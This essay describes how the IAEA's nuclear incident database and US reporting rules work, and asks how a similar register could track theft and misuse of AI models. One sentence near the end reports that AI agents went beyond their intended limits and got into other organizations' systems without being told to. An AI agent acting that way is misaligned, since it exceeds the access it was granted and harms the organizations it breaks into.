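# Incident reporting for AI misuse and theft: can the nuclear trafficking database be adapted to private developers?

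## How states report lost and stolen nuclear material

The Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) is an international register of incidents involving lost, stolen, smuggled or abandoned nuclear and other radioactive material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has run it since 1995. Governments report incidents voluntarily. The register covers material "out of regulatory control", the agency's term for material no longer under the authority meant to supervise it, whether because of a crime, a clerical mistake or neglect. By the end of 2025, the database contained records of 4,626 incidents, and 145 states took part.

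A similar register for artificial intelligence would have to deal with private companies, most importantly the frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it. Misuse means using a model to cause harm, for instance to defraud people, break into computer networks or work on a weapon. Theft means taking the weights, or the means to reproduce or use the model, without the developer's permission. Developers also count distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, as a form of theft when it is done at scale and against their terms.

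One reason to create an AI incident register is that each developer sees only part of the problem. A developer knows about its own customers and the break-ins it detects. A fraud ring that one company bans can open an account with another the same day, and governments have no total count of how often weights leak. Radioactive material poses a related problem because it often turns up far from where it went missing, and the country that finds it needs information from the country that lost it. Governments have voluntarily exchanged such reports for three decades. The nuclear database is therefore an obvious precedent, but how much of it could be adapted for private companies depends on operating details that few people outside the nuclear field know.

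### From smuggling cases to a general register

The first documented cases of nuclear smuggling date from the 1990s, and a few involved kilograms of material that could be used in a weapon. The last seizure on that scale was in 1994, and most other seizures of such material have involved grams, according to Physics Today's summary of the agency's latest figures, *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026).

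In March 1995, after member states had turned to the IAEA for help, its Director General gave the Board of Governors a report on measures against trafficking. The Board asked him to carry out the report's proposals, which included a reliable database of incidents. On 3 August the agency told member states that it was ready to accept reports and invited each to name a point of contact, an official who would send reports to the database and receive them. The IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States’ Points of Contact* (2023), a manual for these officials, gives these dates. The agency could move from mandate to operation in five months, which is quick for an international body, because nobody had to negotiate a treaty first. Some states added older cases, the earliest from 1992.

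In 1996, soon after the database began, the agency split the report form into two parts so that a state could send the basic facts and restrict access to the rest.

At first the register covered only illicit trafficking. In November 2000 the points of contact met in Vienna and recommended a much wider scope, which the IAEA adopted. Since then states have been able to report the unauthorized possession, use, transfer or disposal of material, whether or not it was intentional or involved a border crossing. They can also report losses, discoveries of unsupervised material, and failed or thwarted attempts. The IAEA also encourages reports of scams in which a seller passes off a harmless substance as radioactive. In 2012 the Illicit Trafficking Database was renamed the Incident and Trafficking Database to reflect the wider scope.

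The wider scope brought in many minor events, and the agency then had trouble picking out the incidents it had set up the register to find. From 2006 it sorted incidents into three groups, but these did not clearly show which incidents were related to trafficking, a term the agency struggled for years to define. In July 2015, after the register had run for twenty years, the points of contact approved a framework with a definition. For the purposes of the database only, trafficking means knowingly moving, buying or selling such material without permission, especially where a criminal purpose is proven or possible. The delay left members without a clear count of the worst cases, but states kept reporting incidents, which suggests that an AI register could start while its definitions are still in dispute.

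In 2003 the IAEA moved the register from its Department of Safeguards, whose inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, to a new Office of Nuclear Security. This administrative change may matter more than it seems, because the people who collect states' reports no longer work for the department that inspects those states. That department still receives the reports, however.

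### One report, step by step

Most of the material that states report as lost or stolen consists of radioactive sources for industrial, medical or analytical equipment. Thieves may take such equipment for its resale or scrap value, without any interest in radiation. In a typical case, a thief might break into a parked van and take a density gauge, a portable instrument that contains a small sealed radioactive source and that engineers use to test materials.

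When a radioactive gauge is lost or stolen, the company that owns it is the first to notice. It tells the national regulator, normally because its licence requires it to, and probably calls the police as well. Other incidents are detected in different ways. In the IAEA's model for states, licensed companies discover thefts, losses and misrouted deliveries through inventory checks and alarms. Police and intelligence services find illegal sales, scams and malicious use during investigations, and customs officers intercept unauthorized shipments at the border. Scrap yards and other firms without a nuclear licence find discarded radioactive sources when a load sets off their detectors, or by accident. The agency lists fourteen types of incident, and no single one of these bodies is likely to detect them all.

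All of these bodies should pass what they know to the point of contact. In the Netherlands, the alternate point of contact is Emina Salihovic of the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection. *Missing or Stolen?*, an IAEA article by Gredinger and Kancsar, quotes her as crediting the country's regular reporting to "a solid detection infrastructure" and clear lines for reporting after a detection. Where those lines are missing, the point of contact may never hear of an incident. The IAEA warns, for instance, that police forces may tell only the judicial authorities about a case they are investigating. A state may also classify the information, which is why the point of contact needs a security clearance. The agency advises points of contact to keep, if possible, a national list that includes incidents they have not reported, some of them because they are still waiting for clearance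 to be reported.

Once the point of contact has verified the facts, merged the accounts of the various agencies and obtained permission to send them, he or she fills in an online form. Part 1 holds the data that can go into a table:

- the date and the place of the incident,
- its type and its group (on which more below),
- the material, if known,
- whether the authorities have recovered or seized the material, or otherwise brought it back under control.

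Part 2 describes how the incident happened. For the stolen gauge, Part 1 would give the date, the town, the incident type ("theft"), the isotope and the fact that the gauge is still missing. Part 2 would explain that the driver had left the van outside a hotel overnight and that the thief also took the power tools. Details about the kind of perpetrator, the motive or the state of the police inquiry can follow in a later update, when they are less sensitive. Reports never include the names or other personal details of the people involved.

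A report needs at least a basic narrative to be complete, but the state may restrict who sees Part 2. If it does, the secretariat, the IAEA staff who run the database, uses only Part 1 in its analysis and shares only Part 1 with other states and within the agency until the reporting state lifts the restriction. This lets a government that would never send a full account of an open investigation record that an incident has happened.

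Some points of contact complained about having to file a full form for each piece of contaminated scrap, so the agency made a batch form on which they can list small, frequent incidents every quarter. It covers incidents that have no apparent link to trafficking and involve either contaminated items or radioactive sources below 100 megabecquerels (100 million atomic decays a second). Thefts, however weak the source, and incidents involving nuclear material each need a separate full form.

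When the report arrives, the secretariat notifies all the points of contact and posts the form on a password-protected portal. Each state can give up to five people access, including its point of contact, who then decides who else in the country should know. The IAEA suggests always sending cases with a proven or possible criminal purpose to police and security services, sending everything to the regulator, and deciding case by case what concerns customs officers and private companies. Canada keeps a larger distribution list for police, intelligence and border officers, who get the suspicious cases, and a smaller one for people who review every event for lessons.

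If the gauge turns up abroad, police there can compare the markings on the device, or a photograph of it, with the reports on the portal, and their point of contact can call their counterpart in the country where it went missing. If the owner gets the gauge back, the first official reopens, corrects and resubmits the original report. The secretariat also writes a quarterly bulletin and, every two years, a longer analysis of patterns across all the cases.

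### Three groups, sorted by intent

The 2015 framework groups incidents by whether they were connected to trafficking or malicious use. The reporting state decides this based on what it knows at the time, and can change its answer later. The totals below are for the end of 2025 and come from Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine; the figures for 2024 come from a press release by the IAEA (2025).

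| Group | Link to trafficking or malicious use | Typical incidents | Total, 1993–2025 | Reports in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Confirmed or likely | Illegal sale, smuggling, malicious use, scams | 359 | 3 |
| II | Unknown | Material missing without explanation | 1,120 | 21 |
| III | Absent or unlikely | Accidental loss, unauthorized disposal, discovery of abandoned sources | 3,147 | 123 |

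Some types of incident always fall in the same group. Material that has disappeared goes into Group II, since nobody can rule out theft. Scams go into Group I even though the goods are harmless, because the fraud may indicate an intent to obtain real material. Theft can fall into any of the three groups. The state reports it in Group I if the thief tried to sell the radioactive source as bomb material, in Group III if he clearly wanted only the van carrying it, and in Group II if the police don't know what he wanted.

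Group II is perhaps the most useful category because it lets an official report a theft before establishing a motive. Nearly a quarter of all recorded incidents are in this group, and investigators do not always find out more. Physics Today notes that states have confirmed nearly 4% of recorded thefts as related to trafficking, which is fewer than 30 of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts.

### Who must report, who may look, and how fast

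States that join the nuclear database have no duty to report anything to it. The IAEA states this explicitly in its guidelines, and the point of contact's formal role is to report what the state decides to share. States do have binding reporting duties under other agreements, such as the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and their safeguards agreements with the IAEA, and an entry in the database does not fulfil any of them. The voluntary database therefore supplements several layers of compulsory reporting, both international and national. A government that learns of a stolen gauge has usually been told by someone at a lower level who was required to report it.

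States that join the programme receive the other members' reports, including Part 2 unless the sender has restricted it. States outside the programme may also send reports, and some have, but they receive nothing in return. Access depends on membership, not on reporting, so a member that has sent nothing for years can still read what the others send.

International organizations have more limited access. Interpol, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the World Customs Organization can see Part 1 of each report but not Part 2. They receive the quarterly bulletins but not the analysis produced every two years, because it draws on the narratives. According to an IAEA fact sheet (2019), only a small number of the agency's staff can open the complete database.

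The agency gives the public only totals, through an annual fact sheet of general statistics and some figures in its reports to the Board and the General Conference. A state may not publish another state's data without that state's consent, but it can release its own, as the British government recently did. *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the Home Office released data on eight incidents over ten years, which a British reader could not have learned about from the annual fact sheet alone. The Home Office had already reported all eight to the agency.

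The published totals don't show outsiders why the IAEA's description of organized trafficking has changed. In 2024 the agency said that better-organized trafficking by experienced offenders was rare and that "none have occurred for almost a decade", as quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024). Its 2026 fact sheet, as Physics Today summarizes it, mentions a few such cases over the past decade. The agency may have received reports of new cases or late reports of old ones, or it may just have changed its wording.

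Slow reporting is the system's main weakness. The database's terms of reference encourage states to report within 24 hours if possible, but a footnote to the IAEA's guidelines admits that this is "rarely accomplished in practice". The IAEA interprets "timely" loosely, as the shortest time in which a point of contact can gather enough accurate information to fill in the form. The reasons for delay are mostly legitimate. Laboratories need time to identify seized material, prosecutors hold back evidence, and the official has to collect the permissions described above.

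The nuclear trafficking database is too slow to rely on in an emergency, and the IAEA states explicitly that it is neither an alert system nor an emergency tool. For urgent cases, the agency runs a separate website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies, which designated officials in member states can use around the clock, whatever the cause of the emergency. In some states the same official handles both channels; where different bodies handle them, the agency urges those bodies to stay in contact. One theft may therefore require two reports on two systems, but a point of contact can take a month to establish the facts for the database without delaying an urgent warning.

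### What the totals can and cannot tell

Of the 4,626 incidents on record, 359 (just under 8%) were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. States put 68% in Group III, the category for incidents that are unconnected, or unlikely to be connected, with either. Physics Today reports that 14% of incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium and plutonium, 60% involved other radioactive material, and 26% involved contaminated or other items. At an earlier count, when the database held 3,686 incidents, the IAEA listed 290 as linked to trafficking. Only twelve of those included high enriched uranium, and two included plutonium.

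The database was created out of fear that bomb material would be smuggled, but it mainly records lost gauges, scrap metal and misdirected parcels. This may reflect what actually happens, and the agency considers trafficking rare, mostly opportunistic and driven by money. It may also be that the people who handle the most dangerous material are better at avoiding notice; police have sometimes seized material that nobody had reported missing. It is impossible to tell from the database which explanation is right, because nobody knows what share of all incidents reaches it.

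The yearly figures need even more care, because they count incidents in the year states report them, not the year they happened. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up about 60% from 147 in 2024. The IAEA attributes the increase to retrospective reporting, meaning that states sent in older cases. The agency's totals confirm how it counts, since the 4,390 incidents in the database at the end of 2024 plus the 236 reported in 2025 equal the new total of 4,626. If a state finds ten forgotten thefts from 2016 in its files and reports them now, they raise the current year's figure and leave the 2016 figure unchanged. The form records the dates of both the incident and the report, and officials with access to the portal can search by either, but readers of the press release see only the annual figure.

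Besides late reporting, changes in reporting practice and detection affect the annual count. The count rose from 1993 to 2007, with a marked jump in the last two years that the IAEA attributes to a single state changing its reporting practice. Since then it has stayed around 180 a year. Reports of contaminated goods have risen recently, which the agency attributes partly to more scrap yards and border posts having detectors. Elena Buglova, who directs the agency's nuclear security division, said the 2024 figures showed both a failure to prevent unauthorized disposal and "the efficiency of the detection infrastructure". A rising count can therefore mean more incidents, better detection or an official clearing a backlog of reports. An annual count of AI security incidents would likely be ambiguous in the same way.

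The 236 reports in 2025 came from 34 of the 145 participating states, so 111 sent nothing. Similarly, 32 states reported in 2024 and, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA issues incident-tracking database fact sheet* (2024), 31 did in 2023. Many smaller states may have nothing to report in most years, since even Britain, with its large nuclear industry, had only eight incidents in ten years and so at least two years without any. Other states surely have incidents that their authorities never detect, or detect but don't report. States don't have to file a form when they have nothing to report, so the IAEA can't tell these three cases apart.

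In 2026 the agency emphasized thefts. The database holds 730 thefts and attempted thefts. Almost 55% took place during authorized transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70%. In March 2026 several trade publications printed an incorrect claim about these thefts. Dalton (2026), in *IAEA Says About 55% Of Nuclear And Radioactive Material Thefts Since 1993*, wrote that in more than 59% of the transport cases, "about 400 incidents", the material has not been recovered. Nuclear Engineering International printed the same figure, as did an early version of Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The wording is so similar that all three probably took it from the agency's press release.

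The figure of 400 unrecovered transport thefts is wrong. Fifty-five per cent of the 730 thefts on record is about 400, so 400 is the number of all transport thefts. The unrecovered ones are 59% of that, or about 237. For 400 to be the unrecovered cases, there would have to be nearly 680 transport thefts, which is 93% of all thefts on record rather than 55%. Someone evidently attached the count to the wrong half of the sentence. Nuclear News replaced the number with "in many cases" in a later version of its article. The error counted about 160 thefts as permanent losses when the owner had recovered the material or the attempt had failed. Because the individual reports stay with the participating states, outside readers could catch the error only by checking the arithmetic.

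## Who reports when the holders are private companies

The nuclear database mostly records industrial and medical equipment, and private owners hold much of it. Hospitals, construction-testing firms and companies that survey oil wells use radioactive sources, and ordinary freight companies carry them. Sceptics of the nuclear comparison often object that governments control nuclear material, whereas private companies hold AI models. That is true of warheads, but not of much of the equipment in the database.

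The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes many of the event reports it receives. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 13, 2026* (2026) includes three events that did not involve a reactor or a weapons plant: cleaners working for a Las Vegas heart clinic's landlord threw out a box of the clinic's radioactive sources, a livestock centre in Denver lost eight exit signs containing radioactive tritium, and a Raleigh firm's density gauge fell off a moving vehicle.

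The clinic has no dealings with the IAEA. It told Nevada's regulator, Nevada told the NRC, and any report to the nuclear database would have to come from the federal government. Companies must report incidents to their own regulator, and governments then choose what to tell the IAEA. Private ownership is no obstacle as long as the first step works. The more serious objection to the comparison is that AI companies have few such requirements to report to a regulator.

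### What an American company must report

*Subpart M—Reports* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, sets the basic American rule on lost, stolen or missing material. It uses a list that gives a reference quantity for each isotope, and how quickly a company must phone in a report depends on how large the missing amount is relative to that quantity. *Notification of physical security events*, also in the eCFR, sets stricter rules for reactors and for sites and shipments with the most dangerous material.

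| Deadline for the call | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | An actual or imminent attack that sets off a security response, or an official warning of one within 12 hours |
| 1 hour | Theft, attempted theft or threatened theft of specified amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium; major damage; tampering that interrupts a reactor |
| 4 hours | An intruder who enters or tries to enter a protected area; a newly discovered weakness that could defeat the site's defences |
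| 8 hours | An uncorrected security failure that could let someone in undetected |
| Immediately | Loss or theft of at least 1,000 times the reference quantity, if people outside the controlled area could be exposed |
| 30 days | More than ten times the reference quantity, if it is still missing by then |

The deadline for reporting a loss runs from when the company discovers it, which may be long after the event. Companies report by phone to the NRC's Headquarters Operations Center, unless a state regulates them. Under the eCFR's *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production*, a company that holds as little as one gram of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235, which can be used in bombs, must report a loss or theft within an hour of discovering it.

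Companies used to have to report every security event within one hour, whether it was an armed assault or a faulty alarm. The NRC's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) introduced the graded deadlines, which give companies more time in most cases.

After phoning in a loss, the company has 30 days to send a written report. The report must describe the material, the circumstances of the loss, where the material probably is, any exposure of people to radiation, the efforts to recover it and the measures to prevent a repeat. The names of exposed people go in a detachable part. If the company later learns something substantial, it has another 30 days to report that. The eCFR's *Written follow-up reports of physical security events* also requires a written account after a company phones in a security event.

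Several smaller provisions make these duties easier. A company under attack may call the police before it calls the NRC. It can retract a security report that turns out to be mistaken, and if two rules cover the same loss, it doesn't have to write two reports. Under the eCFR rules for larger radioactive sources, a call about suspicious activity needs no written follow-up, so a company can report a vague suspicion without much paperwork. An AI developer that notices an odd pattern of logins would probably value the same option.

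The regulator also keeps an inventory of the more dangerous sources, called the National Source Tracking System. Whenever a company makes, transfers, receives, dismantles or disposes of a "nationally tracked source", it must report this to the system by the end of the next business day, normally with the serial number. Each January it must check its stock against its entries, resolve any differences and confirm the result by the end of the month. A company that had not reported a lost source would have to file a false confirmation or draw attention to itself by missing the deadline.

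### State regulators, freight carriers and a firm that disappeared

Many American companies report to a state rather than to the NRC. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a state can take over the regulation of most radioactive material by agreement with the NRC, and it must then pass on the reports it receives. The 1961 criteria for these agreements said only that there "should be an interchange" of information on incidents, but the NRC made reporting a condition of the agreements in the late 1990s, according to its *Handbook on Nuclear Material Event Reporting for the Agreement States* (2024). The NRC now checks compliance when it reviews a state's programme. It estimates that a state spends an hour and a half reporting a routine event and three hours reporting a more significant one.

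Freight carriers are an important gap in the licensing system because more than half of all recorded thefts happen in transit. The Department of Transportation regulates carriers, but neither the NRC nor the states license them. If a package goes missing, the company that shipped it must therefore report it. A late package doesn't count as lost if someone can readily trace it. The carrier must separately call a federal hotline within 12 hours if, for instance, the package breaks open or catches fire.

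Cloud providers, which rent out the computers where many developers store and run their models, are in a similar position to freight carriers. A law could require the developer to report a theft wherever the weights were at the time, and give the cloud provider a narrower duty concerning its own machines. Neither would then assume that the other had reported the theft.

Companies may fail to report even when reporting is mandatory. On 30 April 2026, Alabama officials tried to visit Pope Testing Services at its licensed storage address in Mobile. The building's owner told them that the company had cleared out about a year earlier. The company had two density gauges at its last inspection, and their location is unknown. The state last had contact with the company in December 2024 and is considering whether to revoke the licence.

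Pope Testing apparently did not tell Alabama about the loss. The state discovered it because it had an address to visit and a list of the gauges with their serial numbers, but it took more than a year to notice. Other reports in the same bulletin were also slow. The Las Vegas clinic told Nevada about its sources the day after they went missing, but Nevada took another five weeks to tell the NRC. The NRC learned in May about the loss of the exit signs, which was dated 1 December 2025.

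Weak domestic reporting also distorts international data. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), an American research institute, compiles its own *Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* from public sources. In the 2016 edition, 86.7% of the year's cases came from a handful of countries that routinely publish incidents, among them the United States, Canada and France. These countries are unlikely to lose that much more material than everyone else. An international AI register would probably have the same bias at first, and the countries with the best domestic reporting would look the most careless.

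### What AI has instead

In most countries, a company needs no licence to train a powerful model or keep a copy of one. No regulator has a list of who holds which weights, and no official is responsible for collecting reports from companies, police and other agencies and representing the country abroad. If an AI start-up failed and left its servers in a rented building with the weights still on them, nobody would come to check the way the Alabama officials did.

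An inventory would also be less useful for AI than for radioactive material, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original where it was. A regulator could still use it to find out whom to ask. AI developers would be easier to keep track of, since only a few companies train the most capable models, while nuclear regulators have to track clinics and livestock centres. If the duty applied only to frontier developers, the office needed for the whole country would be much smaller than Alabama's office for radioactive material.

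Several organizations already collect reports of AI incidents, but most rely on the press. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews the main collections. The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs with volunteers, had 2,813 reports on 547 incidents by September 2023. The AIAAIC Repository, an independent collection of incidents and controversies, had more than 1,100 entries. The two define harm differently and record different details, so researchers can't easily combine them.

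The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also tracks incidents through the media. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) think that press-based registers capture only a small fraction of incidents (*Message Incoming*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists). The fraction may be even smaller for theft and misuse, because journalists rarely learn of a theft that the developer has kept quiet.

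Other registers record flaws rather than events. The AI Vulnerability Database lists weaknesses in AI systems, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which the US government funds, covers software generally. Entries in the second list describe how someone could break in, but not whether anyone has.

In March 2024, Dixon and Frase found no significant legislative effort in the United States to set up AI incident reporting. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". These laws create a partial lower layer of reporting. However, each authority receives only the reports its own law covers, and a state agency in Sacramento can't represent the United States abroad as a nuclear point of contact can.

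### Who could report, and what each can see

The IAEA's model for states draws on companies, regulators, police, customs officers and scrap yards because each detects different things. Different parties also detect different AI incidents. Developers are the obvious reporters, but they can't see how open-weight models are used after release, because anyone can run the published weights.

| Possible reporter | What they can see | What they usually miss |
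|---|---|---|
| Developers | Questions and answers on their own service, customer accounts, access to the weights | Use of open-weight models; what customers do with the answers |
| Cloud providers | Who rents computers, and large transfers of data | What the customer is running |
| Companies that build products on a model | Their own users and what those users are trying to do | The same users' activity elsewhere |
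| Victims | The harm | Whether AI was involved, and which model |
| Police | Suspects, seized devices, links between victims | Cases that nobody brings to them |
| Outside researchers | Flaws in the models they test, traces of misuse online | The developer's logs |
| Employees | What the company knows but hasn't reported | Events outside their own part of the company |

Developers and cloud providers are the best candidates for a legal duty to report, since there are few of them and they have records nobody else can consult. A duty on victims would make little sense because most can't tell whether the person who defrauded them used a model. Victims and police are still the main source of reports on crimes committed with open-weight models, as scrap yards are for radioactive material that its owner has thrown away. They need somewhere to send a report and a form they can fill in without knowing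 which model was involved.

Employees are a special case because they may be reporting their own employer. Croxton and colleagues want a law that would stop employers from forbidding such reports or punishing employees who make them. They cite allegations that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to keep staff from speaking out. Without such protection, a regulator that relies on developers' reports has little way to learn what they omit, especially if it can't inspect the developers.

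A bank, a police force and a developer might each report the same fraud without mentioning the others, and a register that counted each report as a separate incident would count it three times. In the nuclear system, the point of contact merges such reports before sending anything to the IAEA. An AI register would need an official to do the same.

### Four ways to organize it

Dixon and Frase propose that one national authority set minimum requirements, which other agencies and organizations could adapt to their own fields. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily, while members of the public could report through their own channel. A separate board would investigate the causes of serious incidents, as boards do for transport accidents.

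The paper's case rests on precedents from two other fields. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare, while the government moved towards mandatory reporting for cybersecurity. Of the published designs, this one comes closest to the domestic layer of the nuclear system. It is also very broad, and the paper leaves the choice of reportable incidents to later work. It generally describes an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to harm. Stolen weights that nobody has used yet wouldn't obviously qualify, so a designer concerned with theft would have to add theft explicitly.

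Croxton and colleagues propose that Congress create a voluntary national hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where companies, researchers and the public could report failures, security breaches and dangerous capabilities. They favor NIST because it works with companies on technical standards but doesn't enforce the law against them. Similarly, in aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the regulator.

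The form would require as little information as possible but let reporters add as much as they wanted. Reporters could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Contributors might get earlier or fuller access to the data, but would lose that advantage if they refused to let the hub share even a redacted version of their report. Access to the nuclear database, by contrast, depends only on membership. The scheme would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year, well below the $73.9 million that the US government budgeted in 2024 for a mandatory cyber incident programme.

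A voluntary hub would be quicker to set up than a mandatory system, and companies might tell it about near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) that they would never report to a regulator. But it would make reporting by companies optional, and the nuclear system makes reporting compulsory at that level. When Pope Testing fell silent, Alabama could send officials to its licensed address. A voluntary hub could not distinguish a developer with nothing to report from one that had lost its weights and chosen not to report it. The hub would work better alongside a legal duty to report than in place of one.

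**An international agency with inspectors.** People who call for an "IAEA for AI", as OpenAI's leaders did in 2023, generally mean a body that could inspect AI systems and check whether developers follow safety rules. The nuclear database involves no inspections, and a state can join it with a letter of nomination. Inspectors could find incidents that a developer had concealed, which is an advantage over self-reporting. But governments would first have to agree on inspectors' access to closely guarded commercial secrets, and a reporting system shouldn't have to wait for that agreement.

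**An exchange between national bodies** would be the closest equivalent of the nuclear database. Each country would collect reports from its own companies and decide which to send to a small international secretariat. Both American proposals are for national systems, and neither is modelled on the nuclear database. Croxton and colleagues draw on aviation and cybersecurity, and Dixon and Frase on healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. National systems would have to come first anyway, because an exchange is of little use until several countries have reports to share.

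Even if there are only a few large developers, they should report to a national body, which would then report to the international secretariat. The IAEA receives its reports through national authorities, even from states outside its programme. A national body can order a company to preserve evidence and ask the police whether they have a suspect, or will know who can. The secretariat couldn't do either, and would have to take the company's word for what had happened.

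### One report, from a developer to another country

Suppose a developer in country A finds in its access records that someone used a contractor's login nine days earlier to copy the weights of an unreleased model to a rented server in country B. The developer blocks the login, saves the records and phones its national AI incident office within the hour, as a company that had lost plutonium would. At this point it can report only what was taken, when, and where it went.

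The first question is which country should handle the report. American nuclear regulators faced this question between US states, and the NRC's rules would adapt fairly well. Under those rules, the regulator where the event occurred takes the report. If nobody knows where a radioactive source went missing, the regulator for its last confirmed location takes it. Here both the company and the last authorized copy are in country A, so A's office takes the report.

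Over the next month the developer writes a fuller account. It can use the six headings of the American loss report almost unchanged, replacing people exposed to radiation with people harmed by the model. The office asks the contractor's employer and the police what they know and combines their answers. Nobody can yet say whether the thief meant to sell the weights, use them or embarrass the company, so the office files the case under its equivalent of Group II, which covers unknown intent.

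Country B can't wait a month, because its cloud provider may delete the server as soon as the rental ends. A's point of contact therefore calls B's directly on the first day. The IAEA encourages officials to contact each other this way when an investigation leads abroad. A short entry also goes to the other participating states, giving the date, the type of incident and that the weights are still missing. The office restricts access to the narrative because it names the contractor's employer and describes how the login worked.

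Unlike a stolen gauge, the weights have no serial number, but the developer can compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents. A's office can circulate the hash without revealing anything about the model. Police in country B obtain a court order, and the cloud provider checks whether any file on the server produces the same hash. This check finds only exact copies, because the hash won't match if the thief has encrypted the file or changed a single number in it.

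In this case they match, and B's point of contact sends the result back to A. The office in A updates its entry and warns other developers that use the same contractor. The IAEA suggests a similar step for radioactive material, since companies with similar material have the most reason to want to know about a theft. But the provider's records show that someone downloaded the file to country C before the police arrived. Country C has no AI incident office or point of contact. Officials in A can write to its police or its embassy, but they cannot know whether anyone there will look for the file.

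## What counts as an incident and what a report should say

In that example, officials in countries A and B would both call the copied weights stolen. Other cases are harder to classify. If outsiders get into a restricted model and only experiment with it, one official may record a theft and another a near miss. If a company trains its model on answers collected from a rival's model, one official may record a theft and another a broken contract. Countries can't add up their reports if each official classifies incidents by instinct.

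A designer can measure this problem before the register opens. Two officials sort the same hundred cases without talking to each other, and the designer counts how often they agree. The raw count is too flattering, because officials who mostly choose the most common category will often match by luck. In the nuclear database, Group I holds 8% of incidents, Group II 24% and Group III 68%. Two officials who assigned groups at random in those proportions would still agree in about 53% of cases (0.08² + 0.24² + 0.68²). A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the luck:

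kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the officials agree on 80 of the hundred cases, and would agree on 53 by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.57. That is only a little over half of the possible improvement on chance, which is a good reason to rewrite the definitions.

### The fourteen nuclear types and their AI counterparts

The nuclear incident types are a reasonable first draft for AI, since officials have used them for a decade. The IAEA defines most of them by what happened to the material and uses the three groups to classify motive separately.

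| Nuclear type | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Misuse of a model, for instance for fraud, hacking or weapons work |
| Theft | Copying weights, or taking over an account, without permission |
| Unauthorized possession | Holding a copy of closed weights, or using a restricted model, without permission |
| Unauthorized trade | Selling stolen weights or logins |
| Unauthorized movement | Sending stolen weights to a buyer or another country |
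| Scam | Selling fake weights or fake access |
| Missing | None for weights; the nearest is a large outgoing transfer that nobody can explain |
| Loss | None for weights as such; a mislaid drive with a copy on it |
| Misrouting | Sending weights or login details to the wrong customer |
| Unauthorized shipment | Moving weights without a required permit, but with no link to trafficking |
| Unauthorized disposal | Scrapping a server without erasing the weights |
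| Undeclared storage | A copy on the developer's own machines that its records don't list |
| Discovery | Finding closed weights on a public website or a seized computer |
| Other | An event that fits none of these |

Of the IAEA's terms, "missing" and "loss" apply least well to AI model weights. The IAEA uses "missing" for material that has disappeared with no evidence of theft, loss or misrouting, and "loss" only when the facts rule out deliberate removal. Both definitions require that something is no longer where it should be, but weights stay in place when someone merely copies them.

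An AI incident form shouldn't ask whether the owner has recovered the stolen item, because police who seize a thief's computer can't know whether he made another copy first. The form could instead ask whether the developer has closed the route the thief used, and whether anyone knows of a copy that someone still holds without permission. The answer to the second question will often be "unknown".

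Several incident types do not apply to open-weight models. Nobody needs permission to hold weights that the developer has published, so possessing them is not an incident. The only types that still apply are malicious use, scams, and anything an official classifies as "other".

Whether a sale counts as an incident should depend partly on what the buyer knew. The IAEA counts a sale as unauthorized trade only if both parties know, believe or require that the goods are radioactive. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company SenseTime trained a model on records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, bought from outside data vendors. If SenseTime didn't know where the records came from, the purchase would not count as unauthorized trade under an equivalent test,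 even though the vendor might have obtained them improperly.

The "Other" category would fill up quickly unless the designer decided how to classify incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, mention recent incidents in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their intended limits and got into other organizations' systems. Nobody had told the agents to do this, so it was neither misuse nor theft as defined here. A register could accept such reports, but it should count them separately so that a rise in agent incidents isn't mistaken for a rise in misuse or theft.

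### Weights, access and answers

"Theft" covers three things that a developer can lose, and they need separate categories because the developer can do different things about each.

Once someone has a model's weights, the developer can't take them back. In the best-known public case, a leak in March 2023, someone posted the weights of LLaMA, a Meta model intended for approved researchers, on a public forum. A nuclear official might call the posting an unauthorized transfer and each later copy unauthorized possession, but once thousands of people have downloaded the file, only the original posting is worth reporting.

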